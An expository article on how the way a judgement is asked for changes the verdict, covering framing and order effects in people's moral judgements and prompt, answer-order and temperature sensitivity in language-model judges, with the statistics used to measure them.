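# How the way a judgement is elicited changes the verdict, in people and in language-model judges

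## What does it mean for a verdict to depend on how it is asked for?

People often judge the same thing differently when asked about it in a different way. Rewording the question, reordering the options, or replacing a yes-or-no answer with a ten-point scale can be enough to change the verdict. Psychologists have studied the problem since the 1960s, and philosophers, who rely heavily on judgements about imagined cases, took it up later. Since 2023 it has also become a practical concern in artificial intelligence, where developers use language models to grade the output of other language models and need to know whether the grades would change if the prompt were rewritten.

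In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked the language model GPT-4 which of two chatbots had better answered a user's questions. The user had asked what happens when the US central bank buys bonds, and then how this affects daily life, with three examples. One chatbot replied to the second question with three short, overlapping phrases about the money supply, while the other explained effects on interest rates, inflation and employment. The researchers could instead have shown GPT-4 one chatbot's answers at a time and asked for a score out of ten. Since the answers and the model would be the same, one would expect the winner of the comparison to get the higher score.

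The *evaluator* is the person or model that gives the judgement. Here it is GPT-4; in a psychology experiment it might be a student. The *verdict* is the evaluator's answer about one item, whether a choice, a rating or a label. *Elicitation* is everything about how someone asks for the verdict, including the wording, the order, the answer format, the scale and any earlier questions.

### Procedure invariance

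Decision researchers call the expectation that the two methods will agree procedure invariance, meaning that equivalent ways of asking should yield the same verdict. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* pairs it with description invariance, the requirement that a preference not depend on how the options are described. A framing effect breaks description invariance, because the same facts in different words draw a different verdict. In practice the two requirements are hard to separate, because a new wording usually changes both the description and the question a little.

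Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (2012) point out in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, first published in 1988, that we assume an object has a definite mass and that different measuring procedures will put objects in the same order. If a pan balance and a spring scale gave opposite orders for two stones, we would suspect the instruments. The classical theory of preference likewise assumes that each person has a definite ordering of the options and that any sound method will reveal it.

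Why the assumption matters is easiest to see with money. Slovic describes two bets. One gives an 11/12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1/12 chance to lose 24. The other gives a 2/12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10/12 chance to lose 5. Both are worth nine chips on average. An experimenter can ask a person to choose between them, or can ask for the lowest price at which the person would sell each. Call the likely win H and the long shot L, and call their prices C(H) and C(L). Suppose someone chooses H but puts the higher price on L. If a price marks the sum that the person finds exactly as good as the bet, then:

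C(H) ≈ H ≻ L ≈ C(L) > C(H)

Here ≈ means "as good as" and ≻ means "preferred to". The chain starts and ends with the same sum of money, which would have to be better than itself. So either the person's preferences are circular, or choosing and pricing elicited different preferences.

Someone who acted on both answers could lose money without limit. Suppose they price H at 8 chips and L at 10. A trader sells them L for 10 chips, swaps it for H, which they prefer, and buys H back for 8. They now have no bet and two fewer chips, and their answers would lead them to accept the same trades again.

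Models of rational choice therefore require agreement between methods that *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 2012) calls "strategically equivalent". Not every difference between verdicts violates this requirement. A judge that scores two answers 9 and 9 and then picks one when forced to choose has not contradicted itself, since the scale may be too coarse to register a small difference. A judge that learns something new between two questions can also change its verdict without contradicting itself.

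Two prompts can also fail to be equivalent by accident. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) contains one template for scoring a single response and another for comparing two. Both use helpfulness and accuracy as criteria, but the third criterion is clarity in the scoring template and depth of explanation in the comparison template. A developer who switched from one to the other would change the standard as well as the format, so if a clear but shallow answer then did worse, that would not violate procedure invariance.

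### Two practices that rely on it

Philosophers call one of these practices the method of cases. Someone describes a situation, usually an invented one, and asks whether a concept or a moral rule applies to it. In the standard example, as Stich and Tobia tell it in *Intuition and Its Critics*, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. A bystander could throw a switch and send it down another track, where it would kill one person. A reader named Dannisha has never considered the situation before, but the answer that throwing the switch is permissible comes to her almost at once.

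Whole arguments can rest on verdicts of this sort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) recounts Judith Thomson's case of the violinist. You wake to find that strangers have connected you to an unconscious musician who will die unless you stay attached for nine months. If you may disconnect yourself, then a right to life does not automatically include a right to whatever is needed to sustain life, and a familiar argument against abortion needs another premise. Philosophers long consulted their own verdicts and those of colleagues, while experimental philosophers and psychologists put the cases to larger groups and vary the details.

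Philosophers disagree about what such verdicts are evidence of. Stich and Tobia use a distinction from Alvin Goldman and Joel Pust. On a mentalist view, Dannisha's answer is evidence about her concept of moral permissibility. On an extra-mentalist view, it is evidence about permissibility itself, whatever anyone thinks. Both views need something like procedure invariance, because the font of a questionnaire doesn't affect whether the bystander may throw the switch, and presumably doesn't affect the content of Dannisha's concept either.

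The other practice, using language models as judges, is an engineering shortcut. Open-ended questions have no answer key, older metrics that measure the overlap between texts work badly on them, and human graders are slow and expensive. Zheng and colleagues proposed using strong large language models (LLMs) instead and called the approach "LLM-as-a-judge". A model in this role is a model judge. Zheng and colleagues also released MT-bench, a set of 80 two-part questions for chatbots, with human votes for checking the judges.

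The approach spread quickly. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, describe its use in G-Eval, which grades generated text, and in AlpacaEval, which tests how well models follow instructions. It was later used in Arena-Hard and in WildBench, which draws on prompts from real users. They also point to hundreds of documented deployments in industry.

The verdicts have several uses. Some go into public leaderboards. Others serve as preference labels, which record which of two answers is better. Developers use these labels to train a new model or a reward model (a model whose scores guide the training of another). Verdicts can also affect training directly. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the company has a language model judge the severity of undesirable behaviour and lowers the reward accordingly. Developers also use verdicts in the safety checks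 they publish with a release. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card describes "LLM-based grading models" that check whether an output was unsafe under company policy.

Developers know that such numbers depend on how they produce them. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI advises readers generally not to compare its latest scores directly with those in earlier cards, because policies, graders and datasets change. This is sensible advice about changes the company made on purpose, but procedure invariance concerns changes that nobody expected to matter.

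### Comparing and scoring

Most model judging takes one of two forms. In *pairwise* judging the judge sees a question with two answers and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. In *pointwise* judging it sees one answer and gives it a score. (*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists a further form, listwise judging, for more than two answers at once.)

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) defines a single trial formally. A trial takes in a question q, candidate responses r_A and r_B, a prompt template p and settings θ, which include the choice of judge model, the order of the responses and the temperature, which controls how random the output is. Pairwise judging returns A, B or a tie, and pointwise judging returns a number from 1 to 10. The mapping is stochastic, so the same input can produce different outputs.

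Under procedure invariance, a judge model given the same question and responses should reach the same verdict when the template asks for the same thing in different words. It should also prefer the same response whether that response appears first or second. Favouring an answer because of its place in the prompt is called position bias. Pointwise judging avoids this form of it because the prompt contains only one answer. If one response reliably scores higher than another when each is scored separately, it should not lose when the two are compared directly.

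Developers choose between pairwise comparison and scoring for practical reasons. Comparing every pair among n models takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons per question, or 190 for twenty models, and twice that if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Scoring twenty models takes twenty calls. However, Zheng and colleagues expected scoring to miss subtle differences, and absolute scores to shift more than comparisons when the judge model changes. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) associates pairwise judging with collecting preferences, and pointwise judging with work that needs an absolute standard, such as rubric-based grading and feedback to students. These are good reasons to choose one format over the other, but they give no reason to expect the two to agree.

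### Report, shift or create

An evaluator might give different verdicts on two equivalent questions for several reasons. Slovic opens with a joke about three baseball umpires, borrowed from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler, that helps to sort them out. The first umpire calls the pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". The second umpire's view doesn't explain a changed verdict, since direct knowledge of one's own values should give the same answer every time. The other two views correspond to explanations that researchers take seriously, and the joke leaves out a third explanation.

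On the *report* account, the evaluator had a standing view and the answer conveyed it with some noise. Someone can have a standing view on a case without ever having thought about it. Goldman, whom Stich and Tobia quote, holds that a person who possesses a concept is disposed to apply it in a certain way once somebody raises the case. Linguists reason similarly that a speaker has mental rules that settle whether a sentence is grammatical, and that lapses of attention or memory sometimes produce a judgement the rules do not support. If Dannisha misread a line, asking her again in the same words should usually bring back her normal answer. Her verdicts should change mostly on cases she finds close, and an earlier question should have no lasting influence on her answer to a later one. A question can also bias the report in a constant direction. The two wordings will then keep producing different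 verdicts, but a return to the old wording should restore the old verdict.

On the *shift* account, the question changed the view itself. A version of the trolley story that dwells on the one person on the side track might persuade Dannisha that the bystander should leave the switch alone. We can identify a shift by then giving the neutral version to her and to a similar person who never saw the first version. If her view shifted, she should still lean towards her new verdict, and the other person should not.

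On the *create* account, Dannisha had no view to report or alter, and she formed a verdict as she answered, from whatever the question made salient. If she is asked again and remembers her answer, she may well repeat it, and will look exactly like someone who had a view all along. If she has forgotten it, she will put together a new verdict from the cues in front of her, and it will follow the wording. Repeating a question therefore cannot by itself show which account is right, and the evidence that people construct verdicts comes from more elaborate study designs.

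A person's view on a question can be only partly formed. Fischhoff (2012), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, holds that people cannot know in advance what they want in every situation and have to build specific preferences out of more basic values. Mellers, Weber and colleagues, in *Utility invariance despite labile preferences*, propose that the basic values stay constant while the task changes how people combine them, with the more important attribute counting for more in a choice than in a rating. Suppose one apartment scores 9 for rent and 3 for location, and another scores 5 and 8. If rent carries 70% of the weight in a choice, the first apartment wins by 7.2 to 5.9. If rent and location count equally in a rating, it loses by 6 to 6.5. The verdict changes even though the underlying values don't, so a changed answer is weak evidence that the person had no underlying values.

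A standing view has to be a disposition towards the *same* verdict across equivalent ways of asking. Otherwise the create account has no content, because every verdict could be said to report a standing view. Dannisha, for example, could be said to have been disposed all along to answer yes to one wording and no to the other. It is even easier to say this of a language model, whose fixed parameters determine how probable each output is for each prompt.

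A developer can start every judgement by a model in a fresh conversation, so that nothing carries over from the previous one. An earlier question can then influence the model's verdict only if its text is still in the prompt, and the developer can take it out, whereas nobody can remove an earlier question from Dannisha's memory.

### Stability and correctness

An evaluator can return the same wrong verdict every time. Norman and colleagues give the extreme case of a judge that always picks the answer in position A. It agrees with itself perfectly when the question is repeated, even though it ignores the content of the answers. Swapping the order of the answers exposes this judge. A judge that always picks the longer answer passes both the repetition test and the swap test, but is still wrong whenever the shorter answer is better. Zheng and colleagues propose adding worked examples to the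 prompt as one remedy, but they also caution that a more consistent judge may not be more accurate.

Instability implies error, at least where each item has one right answer. If two ways of asking give different verdicts on an item, at least one of them is wrong. If they differ on 20% of items, their error rates add up to at least 20%, so at least one method is wrong on a tenth of the items or more. Agreement doesn't show that either method is right, because both can give the same wrong verdict. A developer can check a verdict on a mathematics problem against the solution, but philosophers who take a verdict on the trolley case as evidence about permissibility have no independent way to check whether Dannisha got it right.

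## How can an effect of the question be separated from ordinary inconsistency?

Suppose researchers randomly split a large number of people into two groups and give each group a different wording of the trolley case. In one group 40% say the bystander may throw the switch, and in the other 60% do. People in both groups misread questions and waver, so that alone is unlikely to produce a 20-point gap. The wording made a difference, but the two percentages don't show how many people's answers it changed.

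If 40% of people say yes to one wording and 60% say yes to another, the proportion who would change their answer could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. It is 20% if everyone who changes moves from no to yes, and 100% if the 40% who say yes to the first wording all say no to the second while the remaining 60% go from no to yes. For any two shares p and q, the proportion who would change lies between |p − q| and the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q.

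The difference between two groups' percentages is the minimum share of people whose answer depends on the framing, but it can be mistaken for the actual share. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) imagines an action that 90% of people call right under one description and 20% under another, and infers that 70 in every 100 would have given the opposite answer had they read the other description. If some people move against the trend, the number can reach 90. Demaree-Cotton applies the same method to an experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, in which Nick lies to Kathy about a defect in the car he is selling her. When participants read a version about strangers first, 88% rated the lie as worse between friends than between strangers. When they read the version about friends first, 66% did. Demaree-Cotton concludes that a participant's verdict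 had a 22% chance of depending on the order, but the percentages allow anything from 22% to 46%. The difference matters because Demaree-Cotton uses these minimum figures to question whether framing really makes moral intuitions unreliable.

Ratings on a scale have the same problem. McDonald et al. (2021) pooled 146 experiments on moral framing, with almost 50,000 participants, and found an average effect of half a standard deviation in studies that compared groups (0.22 after correcting for publication bias). An average shift of half a standard deviation could mean that everyone moved by that much, or that a quarter of people moved by two standard deviations and the rest didn't move.

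### Asking the same person twice

The obvious approach is to give both wordings to the same people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that comparisons between groups cannot by themselves establish the extent of moral framing effects, and that all earlier experiments on these effects had compared groups. They therefore gave both versions to each participant. *Moral preference reversals* (2024) first compares groups, then repeats two of its experiments with the same people in each condition.

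Asking the same people twice can hide the effect of a change in wording. Many people can still reproduce an answer several minutes after giving it, and they may repeat it, or think the case through again but lean towards their old answer so as not to look inconsistent. Leaving a few weeks between sessions makes them less likely to remember their answers, but it also gives them time to change their minds for reasons unrelated to the wording.

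A changed answer is also weak evidence of a wording effect until we know how often people change their answers when the wording stays the same. We can estimate this by asking some questions twice in identical words, but memory can bias the comparison. People recognise an exact repeat more easily than a rewording, so they may be more likely to remember and repeat their earlier answer. The repeats would then underestimate ordinary inconsistency, and we would attribute some of it to the wording.

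Most of this difficulty disappears with a language model, because a developer can repeat a prompt in a fresh conversation each time. The developer can therefore measure the model's inconsistency directly, which researchers can seldom do with a person.

### Counting changed verdicts

In an invented example, a judge decides whether each of 200 statements is true, answering YES or NO. Wording A asks whether the statement is factually correct, and wording B asks whether it is accurate. The judge says YES to 110 statements under A and 100 under B. It says YES under both wordings to 90 statements and NO under both to 80. Its answer changes from YES under A to NO under B on 20 statements, and from NO to YES on the other 10.

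The *flip rate* is the share of items on which the verdict differs between two ways of asking, here 30 out of 200, or 15%. The totals alone can make the wording seem to hardly matter, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. Here the share of YES answers fell only from 55% to 50%.

The developer then sends each wording a second time. The judge's verdict changes on 10 statements under A and on 14 under B. The average, 12 out of 200 or 6%, is the judge's *test-retest disagreement*. Subtracting this from the flip rate leaves an *excess disagreement* of 9 percentage points, or 18 statements, that the judge's ordinary inconsistency does not account for.

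In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) base a benchmark for model judges on this subtraction. They record agreement instead of disagreement, so a judge sensitive to wording gets a negative score. They also calculate the smallest effect each test could have detected, using the usual threshold of 2.8 standard errors. For the invented judge, that is roughly 8 points if its flips and self-contradictions fall on unrelated statements. An excess of 3 points on 200 items would therefore be inconclusive, and would not show that the wording has no effect.

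### A judge that nearly always says yes

Raw agreement can also make a judge look more consistent than it is. Suppose another judge says YES to 190 of the 200 statements under each wording, but the ten it rejects under A are all different from the ten it rejects under B. Its verdict changes on 20 statements, so its two sets of verdicts agree 90% of the time, compared with 85% for the judge above. Yet its rejections, which are its only informative verdicts, don't overlap at all.

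Cohen's *kappa* corrects for this by asking how much agreement chance would produce, given how often each verdict occurs:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two unrelated sets of verdicts that are each 95% YES agree by chance on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of items. The second judge's kappa is therefore (0.900 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about −0.05, slightly worse than chance. For the judge that said YES about half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.70. Bellibatlu and colleagues report kappa beside every raw figure for this reason. For ratings from one to five, they use a weighted kappa, which counts a one-point disagreement a sixteenth as much as a four-point disagreement.

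Kappa also has a weakness when one answer is much more common than the other. If 95% of the statements are true, a good judge will say YES nearly every time, and a handful of flips among its few rejections will sharply lower its kappa. It is therefore best to read kappa together with the raw rate.

### A judge too noisy to look sensitive

Excess disagreement can mislead in another way, which a little algebra makes clear. Say that for some statement the judge answers YES with probability a under wording A and probability b under wording B, and that separate calls are independent. The wordings then disagree with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). Repeats disagree with probability 2a(1 − a) under A and 2b(1 − b) under B. Subtract the average of the repeats from the flips and nearly everything cancels:

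a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) − [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] = (a − b)²

Excess disagreement is the squared gap between the two probabilities, averaged over the items. The disagreement between repeats has to be averaged over both wordings. If the probabilities are 0.6 under wording A and 0.9 under wording B, the flip rate is 42%, but repeats of A alone disagree 48% of the time, so subtracting only those would give a negative result. A 9-point excess could come from complete reversals on 9% of the items or from a 30-point change in probability on every item. The invented judge's low test-retest disagreement rules out a 30-point change on every item, since two probabilities 30 points apart cannot both be close to 0 or 1.

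Noise shrinks excess disagreement quickly because the measure squares the gap between the probabilities of a YES under the two wordings. For example, a judge might never contradict itself on a repeated prompt but switch from a firm NO to a firm YES on 10% of items when the wording changes. Its excess disagreement would be 10 points. If a faulty setting then replaced half of its verdicts, at random, with coin flips, the probabilities of a YES on those items would become 0.25 and 0.75. The squared gap would fall from 1 to 0.25, and the excess would drop to 2.5 points. The judge would appear less sensitive to wording even though it had become less reliable.

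In a pilot study by Bellibatlu and colleagues, a wrong decoding parameter lowered the judge's agreement with itself to 0.864, and the effect of wording disappeared from the results. They afterwards decided not to interpret any result where a judge agreed with itself on less than 90% of repeats. The rule is reasonable but, as they acknowledge, not neutral, because self-agreement is also one of the two terms in the subtraction. Their pooled results lead to the same conclusions with and without the rule.

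### Splitting the disagreement into parts

Wording is one of several factors that can change a verdict. Researchers who vary several at once usually split the total variation into a component for each factor and one for each interaction, which is the extent to which one factor's effect depends on another. The interactions matter because opposite shifts can cancel out in an average over judges, just as they can in an average over people.

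*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) compares several prompting strategies across several model judges. The choice of strategy explains 1.2% of the variance in scores, while the interaction between judge and strategy explains 5.6%, so a strategy that raises one judge's scores often has little effect on another's or lowers them. On mathematics questions the interaction explains 29.7%, more than the choice of judge does. These strategies may differ in more than wording, so the figures do not measure sensitivity to paraphrase. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, finds a similar pattern in safety ratings, where the prompt has a negligible effect on average but its interaction with the judge explains 12.4% of the variance. In both cases, a reader who saw only the average effect would conclude that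 the prompt hardly matters.

*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to the verdicts of a single judge. It begins with two judges that each pick candidate A half of the time. The first chooses at random, whatever the prompt. The second always gives the same verdict on a given prompt, but chooses A on half of the prompts and B on the other half. Repeating a prompt shows that the first judge is inconsistent, and changing the prompt shows that the second depends on wording.

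Feng and colleagues define total disagreement as the probability that two verdicts on the same item differ when the prompt for each is drawn at random. It is 0.5 for both judges, since two verdicts that are each A half the time differ half the time. All of the disagreement comes from variation between calls for the coin-tosser and from variation between prompts for the other judge.

To account for position bias as well, the researchers show every pair of answers in both orders under every prompt. The total then splits exactly into four components:

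U_total = U_prompt + U_order + U_interaction + U_call

U_call is test-retest disagreement, the chance that two calls with an identical prompt give different verdicts. The other three measure how far apart the verdict probabilities are. For U_prompt, the researchers average each prompt's verdict probabilities over the two orders, then take the mean squared distance of these averages from the overall average. U_order is calculated the same way for the two orders, averaging over the prompts. U_interaction measures the remaining variation, such as when a judge favours the first answer under one prompt and the second under another. The researchers keep ties and invalid outputs in the data as possible verdicts.

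The main source of disagreement differs between judges. On 50 items from LLMBar, a test of whether judges can tell which answer follows an instruction, variation between repeated calls with the same prompt made up 76% of the disagreement for Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba. For Google's Gemma-3-27B, the largest source was the order of the answers, at 69%. Repeating the same prompt with the answers in the same order would have shown most of Qwen's instability and almost none of Gemma's.

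### The correction for too few calls

A researcher has to estimate a judge's probabilities from how often it gives each verdict in a few calls per prompt, and those frequencies differ between prompts even when the wording has no effect. If a judge picks A or B by tossing a fair coin and is called four times per prompt, its verdicts will split evenly only 37.5% of the time, so it will seem to favour A under some prompts and B under others.

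It is possible to work out how much false wording dependence this creates. Frequencies based on R calls have a sampling variance of U_call/R. Averaging over the two orders halves it. Measuring distances from the average of the K prompts, which shares some of the same noise, multiplies it by (K − 1)/K. The uncorrected estimate of U_prompt is therefore too large, on average, by

(K − 1) U_call / (2KR)

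Feng and colleagues remove this excess by comparing only distinct calls with one another. To test the correction, they gave Qwen exactly the same input under six different labels, so the true effect of the "prompt" had to be zero. With two calls per cell (a combination of one item, one prompt and one order), the uncorrected estimate was 0.0406 and the corrected one was −0.0053. An unbiased estimate of a zero effect will sometimes be slightly negative.

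The correction can change which of two judges looks more sensitive to the prompt. On the 50 LLMBar items, with six prompts that differed only in headings and delimiters, it lowered the estimate of prompt dependence from 0.025 to 0.005 for Qwen and from 0.019 to 0.018 for Gemma-3. Qwen had seemed more dependent on the prompt only because its calls were noisier. The method is much better at estimating a judge's average prompt dependence than at identifying the particular items whose verdicts depend on the prompt. When the researchers split 16 repeats of Qwen's calls into two halves and estimated each item's prompt dependence from each half, the two sets of estimates barely correlated (0.15 and 0.20, depending on the split).

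### What happens at a lower temperature

Developers often set a judge's temperature to zero to make its verdicts reproducible. To test whether this also makes a judge less dependent on wording, Feng and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B and the newer Gemma4-31B the same 40 items, half from LLMBar and half from JudgeBench, another test for model judges. They presented each item with 48 rewordings of the instructions, in both answer orders and at temperatures of 1, 0.2 and 0, and called each judge four times for every combination.

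With K = 48 and R = 4, the factor (K − 1)/(2KR) is 47/384, or 0.1224. At temperature 1, Qwen's call component was 0.35386, so the uncorrected prompt estimate of 0.05456 was too high by 0.1224 × 0.35386 = 0.04331, and the corrected estimate is 0.01125. At temperature 0, the uncorrected estimate was again 0.05456, but the call component was only 0.00569, so the correction is 0.0007 and the corrected estimate is 0.05387. After correction, dependence on wording is almost five times as high at temperature 0 as at temperature 1, although the uncorrected estimates are the same.

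| Component | Qwen, temperature 1 | Qwen, temperature 0 | Gemma4, temperature 1 | Gemma4, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.011 | 0.054 | 0.019 | 0.033 |
| Order | 0.055 | 0.178 | 0.058 | 0.063 |
| Interaction | 0.010 | 0.052 | 0.017 | 0.031 |
| Call | 0.354 | 0.006 | 0.045 | 0.000 |
| Total | 0.430 | 0.290 | 0.139 | 0.126 |
| Prompt, uncorrected | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.024 | 0.033 |

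For two wordings with the answers in the same order, Qwen's components imply that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduces the flip rate from about 38% to 11%. Test-retest disagreement fell even more, from 35% to under 1%, so the excess disagreement rose from about 2 points to 11. Counting only flips would therefore make the judge appear much less sensitive to wording at temperature 0, even though the excess had grown.

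Lowering the temperature can increase the prompt component without changing the judge's underlying preferences. Suppose that at temperature 1 a judge picks A 60% of the time under one wording and 40% of the time under another. Lowering the temperature exaggerates both tilts. At 0.2 the judge picks A 88% of the time under the first wording and 12% under the second, and at zero it always picks A under the first and always B under the second. The prompt component rises from 0.02 to 0.29 to 0.50, and the call component falls by the same amounts. If both wordings had tilted the judge towards A, cooling would have brought their verdicts together instead. Qwen's prompt component may therefore have risen because slight leanings previously hidden by noise became fixed verdicts, without any change in how the model read the instructions.

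The most cautious interval that the researchers calculated for the increase from the original calls included zero for both models. They then collected new calls under a plan fixed in advance, and the increase reappeared with intervals well above zero. It also held on 320 new items and with 24 new prompts, though it was always smaller in Gemma4. The researchers checked the rewordings with automated tests rather than human readers, so some of the prompts may differ slightly in meaning. Such differences are unlikely to explain the result, because Qwen's prompt component still rose from 0.007 to 0.046 within a group of twelve prompts that contained exactly the same five sentences in different orders.

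### Whether the more repeatable judge is more accurate

Developers who don't trust a single call often take a vote across several. For each vote, Feng and colleagues drew two prompts and showed the answers in both orders under each, which gave four verdicts. Under their original rule, an answer wins only if it gets more verdicts than any other outcome. Otherwise the judge abstains, which doesn't count as correct. Under this rule, lowering Qwen's temperature from 1 to 0 reduced its accuracy by 1.9 percentage points.

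They then rescored the same votes, this time settling every two-two split between the answers with a fair coin. Under this rule, the lower temperature raised accuracy by 8.0 points. Two-two splits had risen from 19.06% to 38.75% of votes, and a coin gets half of them right on average. Half of that increase is 9.84 points, which is the whole difference between the two results, apart from rounding. With 40 items, neither change in accuracy is clearly different from zero, but the difference between the rules is (95% interval 1.7 to 18.0 points). When the researchers later pooled 240 items, the gain under the coin rule shrank to 2.9 points.

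The splits came largely from position bias. If a judge always picks the answer it sees first, and each answer comes first in two of the four votes, the votes split evenly. At temperature 0, Qwen picked the first answer every time in 905 of the 929 splits the researchers examined. A judge can produce such ties even if it leans towards the right answer. Suppose one judge picks the correct answer 60% of the time regardless of position. The correct answer then wins a majority of four votes 47.5% of the time. Suppose a second judge always picks the correct answer when it comes first, but only 20% of the time when it comes second. This judge is also right 60% of the time on average, but the correct answer wins a majority only 36% of the time, because the votes tie the other 64%. If a coin toss settles ties, the correct answer wins 68% of the time with the second judge and 65% with the first.

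Which rule to prefer depends on how bad an abstention is compared with a wrong verdict. Under the original rule, Qwen's rate of wrong decisions was 12.8 points lower at the lower temperature, but it abstained more often. If a wrong verdict carries a penalty of 1 and an abstention a penalty of c, the researchers estimate that the lower temperature is better as long as c is below 0.87, although their data firmly support this only below 0.165. The choice of rule hardly mattered for Gemma4. Its splits went from 6.9% to 7.8% of votes, and switching to the coin rule changed the effect of temperature on accuracy by half a point.

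## How stable are people's verdicts about hypothetical cases?

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, tested how much people's answers change when the question stays the same. They gave six dilemmas to 288 people, nearly all of them British, and repeated the questions six to eight days later. In each dilemma, someone could save several people by causing one death. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "Definitely should do it" to "Definitely should not do it", with "Neither" in the middle. The researchers changed the characters' names between sessions so that people would be less likely to recognise the stories.

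About half of the ratings (49%) changed, by two points on average. Half of those changes stayed on the same side of the midpoint, so the person gave the same verdict, either more strongly or less strongly. But 14% of all ratings crossed the midpoint, moving by an average of 3.6 points on a scale six points from end to end. Another 11% moved onto or off "Neither".

| Dilemma | Correlation between sessions | Ratings that changed | Ratings that crossed the midpoint |
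|---|---|---|---|
| Kill a healthy patient for organs | 0.61 | 30% | 8% |
| Push a man off a footbridge to stop a railway car | 0.72 | 48% | 10% |
| Smother a baby to hide a group from soldiers | 0.74 | 51% | 12% |
| Lure a shark towards one swimmer | 0.62 | 55% | 16% |
| Kill one hostage so that the others can escape | 0.66 | 55% | 16% |
| Divert poisonous gas towards one worker | 0.55 | 56% | 20% |

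The average correlation was 0.66, a little under the 0.70 that psychologists conventionally accept for a test. But correlation is a poor guide to how often people change their verdicts. Verdicts on the organ case changed least, yet their correlation was the second lowest. A correlation measures how well people keep their places relative to one another. If nearly everyone condemns the surgeon, as seems likely, people's verdicts differ little to begin with, so a handful of reversals will sharply lower both the correlation and Cohen's kappa.

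The changes came from many participants, not just a few indecisive ones. About 54% of people crossed the midpoint on at least one dilemma, compared with about 59% if everyone had been equally likely to cross on any given dilemma.

The difficulty of the case matters more. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) reports experiments in which people decided which of two patients should get the only available kidney, and faced the same choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time on controversial pairs and about 1% on uncontroversial ones. They also changed their answers more often on choices they found difficult or took longer to make. Another kidney experiment followed more than 400 people through three to five sessions and found that they changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time.

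People wavered mostly on close cases, as the report account predicts. This does not rule out the create account, because people would also waver on those cases if they were making up an answer each time. The results do provide a test-retest baseline of about 14% for experiments on wording that use dilemmas like these.

### Whether people had changed their minds for reasons

Some of these people may have thought again and reached a better answer, which would be no cause for concern. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong therefore invited everyone back for a third session a week later, and 241 people gave usable answers. This time 43% of ratings changed and 12% crossed the midpoint.

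A change of mind that rests on reasons should last. But Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that people who had crossed the midpoint between the first two sessions had about five times the odds of crossing it again between the second and third. Applied to the average rates, this odds ratio implies that roughly a third of the people who crossed once crossed again, compared with about 9% of the others. Their conclusion that the changes did not generally persist is a little too strong, since by this estimate most people who crossed once did not cross back.

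A simple model helps to interpret that third. Suppose someone's leaning never changes, and they say yes to a dilemma with probability p each time. The chance that their first two answers differ is 2p(1 − p). The chance that the third answer then returns to the first is the chance of yes-no-yes or no-yes-no, which is

p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p)

If the answers merely fluctuated, half of the people who changed would therefore change back, whatever their leaning, while almost nobody would if every change were lasting. The observed third is closer to what fluctuation would produce, but some of the changes may have lasted. The model also leaves out the midpoint of the scale, and some people may have moved back only that far.

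The self-reports are stronger evidence. At the third session, 16% of participants said they had changed their mind about at least one dilemma because they had thought about it or discussed it with someone. These people accounted for 17% of the changed ratings between the first two sessions and 19% of the midpoint crossings, so they changed their ratings hardly more than anyone else did. Scores on tests of open-minded thinking, enjoyment of hard thinking and cognitive reflection also did little to predict who would change. People often misjudge why they think what they do, so some reasoned changes may have gone unreported, but it is unlikely that most did.

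### Push before Switch

Other experiments change the order in which people see the cases. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, almost all of them PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each person rated two trolley-type cases from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

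Everyone saw Switch, the standard trolley case with a boxcar instead of a trolley. Half also saw Push, in which someone saves the five by shoving a hiker wearing a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path. The other half saw Drop instead, where a lever opens a trapdoor under the victim.

| Case | Average when shown first | Average when shown second |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
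| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |

People rated each case closer to its partner when it came second, but the rating for Switch moved by a full point and the rating for Push by only 0.3. The share of people who gave the two cases the same moral rating therefore rose from 24% when Switch came first to 45% when Push came first. For Switch and Drop, the figures were 46% and 70%. Several other experiments have also found that people approve less of Switch after judging Push.

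Schwitzgebel and Cushman observe that Switch ratings change easily and tend to match whatever rating came before. A likely reason is that people feel less strongly about Switch. Someone who has just condemned Push and wants to treat similar cases alike can rate Switch a bit worse without much discomfort. But someone who has just accepted Switch would have to accept shoving a man to his death to be consistent, and few people will do that. Drop fits this explanation, since it drew milder condemnation than Push and its ratings shifted more. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's retests fit too. Their gas case, in which someone presses a switch to redirect a threat, was the least stable of the six, while the footbridge case was among the most stable.

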